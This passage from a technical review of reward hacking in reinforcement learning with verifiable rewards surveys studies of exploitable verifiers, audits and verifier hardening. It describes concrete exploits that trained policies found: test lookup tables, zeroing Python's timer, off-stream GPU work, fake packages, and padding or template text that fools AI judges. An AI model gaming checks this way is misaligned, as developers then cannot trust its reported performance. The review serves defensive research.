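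Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on in full. The arithmetic supports this for their reward. If one response earns 5 points and the other seven lose a point each, the first has an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. But with the usual rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a lone success has an advantage of 1 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so the division magnifies it. GRPO's relative safety in this experiment may therefore depend on the scale of the reward, and it might not hold for ordinary unit tests.

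There are other reasons for caution. RLOO also reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of the same process when training ended. The RLOO runs also differed in that the reward itself included the penalty for moving away from the starting model. All the models came from one family, and near misses earned a point, so training could reward partial progress, which most pass-or-fail evaluators don't do.

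Exploits can take hold under either RLOO or GRPO. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a detector that measures how much reasoning a model needs before it can pass the verifier. With both algorithms, the detector's score rose sharply when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began to exploit a loophole, while the score of a model that didn't exploit it stayed flat or fell.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause a problem when the reward includes small bonuses. Suppose all eight rollouts fail a long task, but one earns 0.01 for some incidental behaviour. The division gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it alone had solved the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that for agents on long tasks with rare successes, removing the division was enough to turn training from catastrophic to benign. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that the division makes updates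 noisier on prompts where the reward hardly varies, which is where a lone exploit would appear.

### What the training record can't reveal

The average reward rises when exploits spread, just as it does when the policy gets better at the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that examining the training record more thoroughly doesn't reveal which is happening. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward, gradient and parameter, provided that its only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts.

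The proof compares two situations that produce the same record. Suppose a customer asks for the prime-counting function, with the prompt and tests from the running example. In one situation, the customer wants a function that works for every n. In the other, the customer needs only the three values in the tests, so a lookup table would be enough. Both training runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they sample the same programs, get the same test verdicts, and make the same updates. The next batch is therefore identical too, and by induction the two records match at every step.

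An alarm that depends only on the record must then go off in both runs or in neither, so it either misses the exploits in one run or raises a false alarm in the other. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the alarm would go off with the same probability in both runs.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong also isn't enough to identify them. For any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong, swapping the labels gives another division that also fits the record. A guess about any particular response is right under one division and wrong under the other, so the chance of error is 50% or more under at least one of them.

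The same swap means that, without further information, no adjustment to training can guarantee that exploits become rarer and correct responses don't, because an update that achieves this under one labelling has the opposite effect under the other. This includes the common penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The penalty does limit the damage, because if the divergence is K, the probability of an exploit can differ from its initial value by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty limits improvement in the same way, and if the policy already exploits less often than the starting model, it can push the policy back towards exploits.

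These results rule out guarantees, but they don't imply that every monitor fails in practice. Someone who knows what a prime number is can read the lookup table and see that it's wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. The detector in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* instead assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. This often seems reasonable, but such a detector could miss an exploit that needs long and careful reasoning.

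Researchers can also monitor training with a second, better verifier whose scores aren't used to train the model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models with 4 billion parameters against deliberately faulty verifiers, on a task based on policy rules written as program code. An exact verifier separately scored every rollout, which showed the gap between proxy and true reward at each step. In every replication, training on one of the faulty verifiers led to lower true reward than training on exact rewards, and the difference was significant in most of them. In most real projects, developers don't have an exact verifier for this comparison, and would train on it if they did.

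### What audits can do

The missing information can come from audits, in which a person or a more reliable check determines whether an accepted response is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the audit results to correct the update. The basic correction is to estimate which direction in parameter space makes the audited exploits more likely and move the policy in the opposite direction.

That alone could also suppress correct responses, because the two share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, a step called projection. Acceptance then grows as fast as it would have without the correction. Since every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses.

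If the audits cover all the exploits and the correction stays effective throughout, the hacked share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D/4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how well it can act on exploits without changing acceptance, and D is the strongest pressure towards exploits from the verifier's reward. The effect of the initial hacked share, q(0), fades over time, but the limit that remains is D/(4λκ), so continued pressure from a faulty verifier can sustain some exploitation. Doubling the strength of the correction halves that limit if the pressure stays the same.

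Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table of rules, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was an exploit. Fine-tuning first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each training run then used 320 responses, and the results are averages over five runs:

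| Training | Audits per run | Correct on test prompts | Exploits on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 292.6 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited at random | 72.0 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

At the end of training without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so the reward curve would have looked excellent. Adding about 72 audits per run to the same training produced a model that was nearly always right.

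Projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. Without it, the model was correct 98.4% of the time with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits, slightly better than with projection. But the model improved faster with projection. After five of the 20 rounds under full auditing, it was correct 85.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% without projection. Projection could also remove most of the correction if most of the growth in acceptance comes from the exploit, because suppressing the exploit would then slow that growth too.

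The experiment also started with exploits more common than correct answers, so it doesn't show that audits can stop a rare exploit early. Random audits are inefficient for that. If exploits make up 1% of accepted responses, 72 random audits have only about an even chance of catching at least one.

An exploit gets its largest advantage in the groups where the fewest rollouts pass, which suggests that it is better to audit those groups first, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They also give a caught exploit a lower reward than an honest failure, which is necessary to push the policy away from the exploit. If one exploit passes, the other seven rollouts fail, and the audit only lowers the exploit's reward to that of a failure, then all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect. In the LeetCode environment, a pass earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure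 0.5, and a caught exploit −2.5. In the example group, this exactly reverses the original advantages, so the exploit gets −2.65 instead of 2.65.

They continued training Qwen3-4B in that environment from a point where about a quarter of its rollouts were exploits, with a budget to audit a third of the passing rollouts. When the audits went to the groups with the fewest passes, exploits fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When groups were audited in random order under the same penalty and budget rule, exploits still made up 36% to 52% of rollouts in the last ten of 40 steps. Targeting also took about half as many audits, because the budget shrank as exploits disappeared. When caught exploits were scored as ordinary failures instead of receiving the penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups.

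The results were similar in Countdown-Code, the number game in which the model can edit its own target. On held-out puzzles, targeted audits came within about two percentage points of auditing every passing rollout, while using 28% as many checks.

Li and colleagues assume that the stronger verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. This assumption is safer when the verifier audits occasionally than when it scores every rollout, but the audits still affect the reward, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit the verifier's errors too. Their runs also began after the exploits had become common. Auditing lone passes on hard tasks might catch a new exploit much earlier than random audits would, but they did not test this.

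## What a rewarded exploit does to the real task

An exploit can spread without doing much harm, or it can leave a model unable to do the task. Zhang's leaky tests had almost no effect on held-out performance, while the model in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task was correct on 2% of prompts by the end. The outcome depends mostly on what else the policy learns along with the exploit, which is hard to predict from the evaluator's error rate.

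### Errors planted in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues studied this question using arithmetic problems because a perfect checker for them is easy to write. Each problem is a chain of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models that had not been instruction-tuned, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step. In each run, they introduced one kind of error into the checker used for training. They also scored the same rollouts with an error-free checker, whose scores did not affect training.

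They describe learning as delayed if the true reward lags behind that of an error-free run but ends up close to it. It plateaus if it rises and then stops well short, and it collapses if it falls. This is how often the trained models solved new problems in one attempt:

| What the checker did wrong during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
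| Rejected half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as theory predicts. But OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after training with half its correct answers rejected, and this is a delay only if longer training would close the gap.

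Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and at first nearly all answers were. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, though, the policy can't avoid rejection and gets no useful signal there.

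Accepting near misses caused learning to plateau. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the models had hardly any failures to compare against and little left to learn from. They kept what they had already learned, because an approximately correct answer takes much of the same work as an exact one.

For Qwen, the "Certainly" plateau was mainly a loss of reliability. With 16 attempts per problem, that model solved 90.0% of the problems, close to the error-free model's 91.0%. In the collapse, training with the "python" error suppressed an ability that the model already had. The untrained model could solve 86.2% of problems in 16 attempts, but after this training it solved 4.0%.

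### The behaviour that comes with a trigger

Both words earned full reward whatever the answer, so the policy could have added either one to an otherwise normal solution. It did this only with "Certainly", which it wrote before working through the sum correctly. With "python", it began to write Python-like code and then made up the output. On the problem above, it gave −033.054 when the answer is 79.637. In the model's earlier training text, "python" presumably appeared mostly around code, so rewarding the word also rewarded writing code instead of doing the arithmetic.

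Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage of a trigger. For every sampled response, they calculate the group-relative advantage it would have under a perfect checker, and then average over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses containing trigger t

Suppose half the responses in every group are correct, so each correct response has a true advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If 70% of the responses with the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If only 30% are correct, it is −0.4. A positive value means rewarding the trigger also tends to reward correct work.

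They tested the idea with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate copy of OLMo3-7B for each. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training. These examples cover the four combinations:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | What the model learned | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | To use the phrase in mostly correct additions | 0.68 |
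| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | To use the phrase in mostly correct solutions | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | To solve the problem without the phrase | 0.89 |

A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage causes collapse, because training reinforces behaviour that interferes with the task. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage, even a rarer one, spreads along with correct answers until nearly every response passes, and the result is a plateau. A rarer trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear. Responses containing "let me verify" always passed, but correct answers were nearly three times as common at the start and probably displaced them through the competition between accepted responses described in the previous section.

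The examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of this result, that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. For three of the phrases, the final true reward falls as this product rises, from 0.89 for "let me verify" (product about −0.008) to 0.72 for "add the first" (0.011) and 0.68 for "to the result" (0.033). But "reason step by" has the lowest product, about −0.017, and its final true reward is only 0.02. The sign of the advantage and the initial frequency therefore have to be considered separately.

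The association also depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, rewarding "python" did no harm because the model never wrote the word. Rewarding "certainly" led to a much lower plateau than in the base models. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model could already give many correct answers without that opening, so the word had little connection with correctness. Accepting near misses only stalled the base models, but it made this model's performance fall unless the margin was as small as 0.01%.

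The damage also depends on how reliably the exploit is rewarded. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, neither base model collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps, though it stayed below the level of the error-free run. A model that adopts an exploit early in training can therefore return to solving the real task if the exploit sometimes fails.

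### Why a narrower error did more harm

Egashira and colleagues tested whether a checker is safer when it accepts fewer wrong answers. They halved the range of near misses it accepted, allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. If the correct answer is 100 and the margin is 10%, the original checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, while the narrower one accepts only 100 to 110.

The narrower, one-sided range did more harm, especially to OLMo, although nearly every wrong answer eventually passed under both ranges. The correct answer is in the middle of the symmetric range, so aiming for it is also the best way to stay within the range, but it is at the edge of the one-sided range. If the correct answer is 100, a policy that aims for it and makes small mistakes will often land just below and fail, while one that aims for 105 has room on both sides. Egashira and colleagues likewise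 suggest that the one-sided range pushes the model towards systematic overestimates or underestimates.

Judging a checker by its initial error rate can be misleading. Training against the narrower checker produced a worse model, even though every wrong answer it accepted would also have passed the wider one.

### Occasional use of a perfect checker

Developers with a reliable evaluator that takes too many resources to use throughout could alternate it with a less demanding one. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their faulty and perfect checkers. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned a plateau into something closer to a delay, but only slightly slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing the collapse took the perfect checker on every second step, which avoids only half of the perfect checks.

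In most runs, alternating between the two checkers did not remove the exploit. The models learned to use the trigger and solve the problem in the same response, so the faulty checker passed almost everything. Steps with that checker then contributed almost nothing to training, and the models learned arithmetic only on the steps with the perfect checker. This is a good outcome for the task, but the models still use the trigger. If developers stop using the perfect checker, the faulty one will still reward responses that use the trigger, whether or not the answer is correct.

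### An evaluator that rewards padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task in which answers vary in quality, unlike in arithmetic, but the true reward can still be computed exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. The model has to explain a decision by citing the facts that mattered. Because each fact has only a few possible values, a program can check all 124,416 combinations and work out which facts determine the decision.

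The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited facts that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers:

true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

with deductions for a wrong decision or an overlong text. One faulty verifier, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision. Citing more facts can never lower that score. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the true reward was 0.55, but the proxy gave it a perfect score.

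*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes training Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against this proxy and several other verifiers. All the runs started from a fine-tuned model with a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds:

| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Steps without a learning signal | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
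| Checks only that the cited facts are sufficient | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact's cited status 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the rules | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses an AI model to identify the cited facts | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

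In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy reward on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average, so most of the proxy run's shortfall was a failure to improve rather than a decline. The model became somewhat worse at explaining decisions, but the damage was much milder than in the "python" collapse.

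The verifier that checked only the decision was not exploited, but it did harm in another way. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every rollout in a group usually got the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal, and the model learned nothing from them about how to explain its decisions.

Random misreadings also left the model worse than it started, which is more damage than Egashira and colleagues found from random noise. But a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts corrupts about 80% of responses. Optimiser settings also mattered, since the same noise reduced the true reward to 0.083 in an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates.

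#### Auditing the verifier before training

The selection errors in the table come from an audit that needs no trained model. The researchers write explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and score them with the verifier. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, with ties counting as half. A verifier that checks only the decision gives the same score to good and bad explanations with the same decision, so its selection error is close to 50%.

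Ranking matters because the group-relative advantage compares rollouts with each other. The outdated rules gave scores that were far too low, but they usually put explanations in the right order and did no clear harm. A verifier's average bias matters too. Errors that overrate responses can make a bad habit pay, while errors that underrate them mostly waste good examples. The paper combines these ideas in a formula for the damage, defined as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier:

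damage ≈ c × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The constant c was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the formula predicted damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.207, close to the observed 0.204, but that run was one of the 13 used to fit the constants. For the verifier that checked only the decision, the formula predicted less than half of the observed damage, even though that run was also used in the fit.

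The formula failed when tested on a second implementation. In the first replication, it predicted a damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency proxy, but the observed value was 0.084. The damage was positive in all ten replication runs but smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an original average of 0.218. Further experiments ruled out three explanations for the difference: the number of trainable parameters, their numerical precision, and the numerical precision of the base model. The cause is still unknown.

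The general pattern held up better. The model padded its explanations in every replication of the sufficiency run, and the recall-only verifier, which also overrates padded explanations, again did substantial damage. The audit is therefore somewhat useful for ranking verifiers by risk, but its numerical forecasts don't carry over even to another implementation of the same task.

### A judge that credits too much

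For open-ended questions, no program can compute the true reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

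A check every 25 steps measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. Newly credited criteria were those the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

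The model trained with the weak judge first got better at the real task and then got worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement, although its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

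Throughout training, the judge made the same few kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. Training made these mistakes more frequent, but the policy did not discover a new kind of trick halfway through. The decline began when the growth in undeserved credit outweighed the real improvement, which had probably been masking the harm.

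Even the improvement under the stronger judge may be partly an artefact. Judges that did not see the rubric usually preferred the untrained model. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, so a higher score there doesn't show that the answers improved overall. The stronger judge also helped according to the ratings made without the rubric, roughly halving the decline in overall quality.

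Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without the panel. They sample responses from the policy while it can see the rubric, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. The measure could help developers decide when to stop, but it only works once training is under way.

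### Can the damage be predicted before training?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that the initial error rate doesn't determine the outcome. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* proposes that selection error does. The two claims are compatible so far, because selection error measures how a verifier ranks responses and can be high even when the error rate is low.

Selection error can't explain the difference between Egashira and colleagues' results for "Certainly" and "python", however. Suppose an audit uses one correct and one wrong response that contain the word, and one correct and one wrong response that don't. Pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives four pairs. In the two pairs where the wrong response contains the word, both responses pass, and each tie counts as half an error. The checker ranks the other two pairs correctly, so the selection error is 0.25 for either word.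 Yet Qwen ended at 64.3% with one and 0.6% with the other. The direction of the bias can't explain the difference either, because both checkers overrate responses.

A developer would also need to know about the policy, specifically how often the model uses each word and what kind of solution comes with it, which means sampling the model and checking some of its responses. The replications support this. Training Phi-3.5-mini against the sufficiency proxy did no clear damage at first (0.017, well within the margin of error), but after longer fine-tuning of the starting model the damage was 0.087, even though the audit of the verifier was identical in both cases.

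Sampling also has limits. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on mathematics problems in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the AI judge accepted. All ten runs used the same judge and starting model, so an audit before training could at best have estimated the risk of collapse, not identified which runs would fail.

Some narrower predictions do work. Across problems, the leaks Zhang found in the untrained model's programs had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward during training. But Zhang describes this as a forecast of "exposure, not final damage". The evaluator's overall accuracy is also a rough guide. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, and judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far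 more accurate one added only 0.8 points.

Developers can often tell beforehand which responses an evaluator will reward too highly, and sometimes whether performance on the real task is likely to plateau or collapse. Nobody has yet shown that developers can predict how much performance will be lost.

### How far the small experiments carry

Plateaus and collapses also occur without planted errors and outside arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a mathematics policy whose accuracy fell from 71% to 31% when the whole reward came from a model that scores individual solution steps. In Countdown-Code, the number game with an editable checker, true reward collapsed in models that had learned the exploit from their fine-tuning data but only plateaued in those that found it during reinforcement learning. Both groups had the same evaluator, which again suggests that the starting policy affects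 the outcome.

There is less evidence about the effect of model size. Egashira and colleagues found the same delays, plateaus and collapses in OLMo3-32B, but trained it for only 250 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credits grew similarly in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but ran each configuration only once. The access-rule experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters. An attempt to repeat them with 14 real public policies was inconclusive because the task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps.

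The choice of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Relying on Qwen can distort measurements of real performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards, but it also gained 21.4 points with random ones, possibly because the benchmark was in its earlier training data. Such a model could appear to improve even while an exploit was harming its performance on the real task. Egashira and colleagues avoided this by generating new arithmetic problems for every step.

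Of their findings, the disappearance of rare harmful triggers calls for the most caution when applied elsewhere. "Rare" in their experiment meant about 5% of responses, but the fake test function in the LeetCode environment took over from an initial rate more than 50 times lower. Careful addition also helps with every problem in an arithmetic set, so a trigger word lacks the advantage that a single exploit has in programming, where different problems need different solutions.

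## Why an exploit tends to work in one environment only

An exploit that has become common in one environment may be missing from the next because it does not work there or because the policy does not try it. Researchers can check the first explanation by giving a response the policy has already written to a different evaluator. To check the second, they have to sample new responses in the new environment. Those samples are evidence of the policy's habits, which may carry over to more environments than any one exploit does.

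Almost by definition, an exploit works only where the policy can trigger the error behind it, so how widely it works depends on how many tasks share that error. It also depends on how broadly we describe the exploit. A table containing 4, 8 and 25 passes only the tests for counting primes, but the general method of copying expected values from the prompt works on every task that shows all its tests.

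### From one weak test to a judge that scores everything

The narrowest exploits rely on a flaw in a single task's tests. The bugs in Zhang's experiment were of this kind. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a more deliberate example in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. An AI agent was asked to write a script that monitors disk health. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and chose its report from file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so it is useless on any task without those files.

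A single task can have several such flaws. For example, one task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed its tests by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or replacing the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

An exploit works on more problems when the whole environment uses one checker. The fake test function in the LeetCode environment worked on all 992 problems because the same function call determined each result.

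A flaw in a harness, the shared code that runs and scores submissions, can make the same exploit work across many tasks. In the KernelBench benchmark, models write programs for graphics processors, called kernels, that must match a reference program's output and run faster. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that all the tasks use the same timing code. If a submission replaces Python's timer with a function that always returns zero, the harness computes an infinite speedup whatever the kernel does.

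*CUDA-L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster kernels, found a similar exploit in how KernelBench measured time. The harness timed only the main stream, or queue of work, on the graphics processor. The policy learned to put work in additional streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. *CUDA-L1* reports that 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) did this, for an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Agents used the same trick on a different kernel benchmark, where *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counts it in 100 submissions, or 2.5% of the total. Extra checks there rejected those submissions, so the trick did not work.

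Repairs provide further evidence that tasks share flaws. Zhong and colleagues used AI models to attack and patch the verifiers of many KernelBench tasks, and reused patches for shared code across tasks. The final verifier for one matrix multiplication task blocked every test attack, though all its defences came from 13 other tasks. When the attacking model couldn't read the verifier's code, sharing patches lowered the success rate of later unguided attacks on this task from 20% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, whose command-line tasks have more varied tests, the rate was 24.0% without sharing and 22.3% with it.

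A judge or reward model that scores every kind of response can have the most widely exploitable flaws. If it favours long answers, padding may raise scores on both medical questions and poetry. But the exploit still depends on the evaluator. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a single opening brace worked on one judge far more often than on another.

A severe exploit can work in fewer environments than a mild one. Wang and colleagues order exploits by what they act on, from surface features such as length up to tampering with tests and tools, and describe this order as an escalation. Replacing the program that lists screen resolutions is tampering, but it works on only one task. Padding an answer, which is at the bottom of their order, can work almost everywhere a particular reward model is used.

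### The same response under a different evaluator

The clearest evidence that an exploit is local comes from scoring the same response with two different verifiers. EleutherAI's djinn library makes this easy because each faulty verifier is vulnerable to its own kind of exploit and to none of the other 25. A program that exploits one faulty verifier fails under all the others, and under the secure verifier too. Since the designers made each flaw exclusive, results from djinn don't show how local exploits are in ordinary environments. The library is more useful for studying habits. If a policy starts using a kind of exploit that never appeared in its training, it must have learned something broader than the exploits that earned it reward.

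In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied the double check to their logic checker, which accepts a list of labels instead of a rule. The tasks describe trains, and a correct answer is a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

The second check renames every train and car but leaves colours and other attributes alone. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that names "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. The two tasks are logically equivalent, so an answer that passes the first check and fails the second must have depended on the names. The check also catches lists disguised as rules, such as a GPT-5 answer that consisted of one condition for each named car.

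Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed only the original check, while GPT-5 gave four. The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards gave none, though this classification is partly a guess for the commercial models.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were then trained, one against each check. With the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250, then separated, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The exploit therefore depended on a checker that kept the names fixed, at least in this one kind of puzzle and with one training run per check.

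In *Gaia2*, by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), an exploit depended on the task's structure as well as on the judge. Gaia2 is a simulated smartphone on which an AI agent sends messages, edits calendars and orders taxis. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with the correct ones, requiring an exact match for details such as an email's identifier and using an AI judge for free text. In the search tasks, the agent only has to look things up and send one message with the answer, so the reward depends largely on the judge's assessment of that message.

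During reinforcement learning, the policy began to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the agent said it had found the user's most frequent contact, then wrote a long series of nested template commands in place of a name. The judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the style of the text, and the exploit stopped. They saw no new exploit in follow-up experiments, but they don't report exploit rates or how long those runs were. They observed the exploit only in search tasks, probably because the other tasks in which the judge reads free text also require exact details to match.

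An AI verifier for mathematics was also exploitable in a way that the alternatives were not. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares several verifiers during training on the same problems, using GPT-4o as an independent judge. With a small verifier that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 iterations. The two stayed close with the other verifiers, including the same model before fine-tuning.

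### When several evaluators have the same flaw

If each evaluator has its own flaws, combining several should make them harder to exploit. Suppose five reward models give a response the same score, except that one adds an undeserved 5 points for a certain phrase. The phrase raises the average score by 1 point but doesn't change the lowest score. A policy trained on the lowest score gains only from flaws that all five models share.

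*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea using a "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. Combining five reward models almost always worked better than using one, so part of each model's error was not shared by the others. In reinforcement learning, two cautious ways of combining scores reduced the decline in true reward, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

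*Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined responses that still fooled an ensemble of reward models because all the models shared the same error. In the human preference data, the preferred responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones. After training, the policy's responses were much longer than either. All the reward models had learned that longer was better and applied this far beyond the lengths in their data, so their scores did not differ enough to reveal the error.

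*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises later evidence that ensembles of evaluators hold up better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, all the members share some failures. Changing the evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee that an exploit will stop working, since a judge built from similar data may have the same flaw.

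### Does closing one flaw only lead to the next exploit?

Wang and colleagues argue that ad-hoc patches are insufficient, and evidence from other projects supports this view. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, every copy of their model switched to the third. *Kevin* (2025), another project on training models to write kernels, describes a similar sequence. A 7-billion-parameter model copied the reference program instead of writing its own. The developers moved to a stronger model, which rewrote simple operations but left unchanged the slow ones, which were the only ones worth speeding up. They then gave zero reward to any response that used the original library's operators.

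In both cases, though, the old exploit stopped earning reward once its flaw was gone, and the policy needed a different flaw to exploit. The objection is therefore compatible with the claim that exploits are local. It is about whether patching can ever be enough, which depends on how many flaws remain and how hard they are to find.

Zeng and colleagues measured this over 15 rounds of repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They first moved the tests into a separate environment, so that only the agent's output files could affect them. In each round after that, one copy of a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked the verifier with full access to its code, and another copy patched whatever the attacker had exploited. Before accepting a patch, they confirmed that known honest solutions still passed and that a model could still solve the task without cheating. They then told a stronger model, Claude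 Opus 5, to cheat:

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded without seeing the verifier | Attacks that succeeded with its code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

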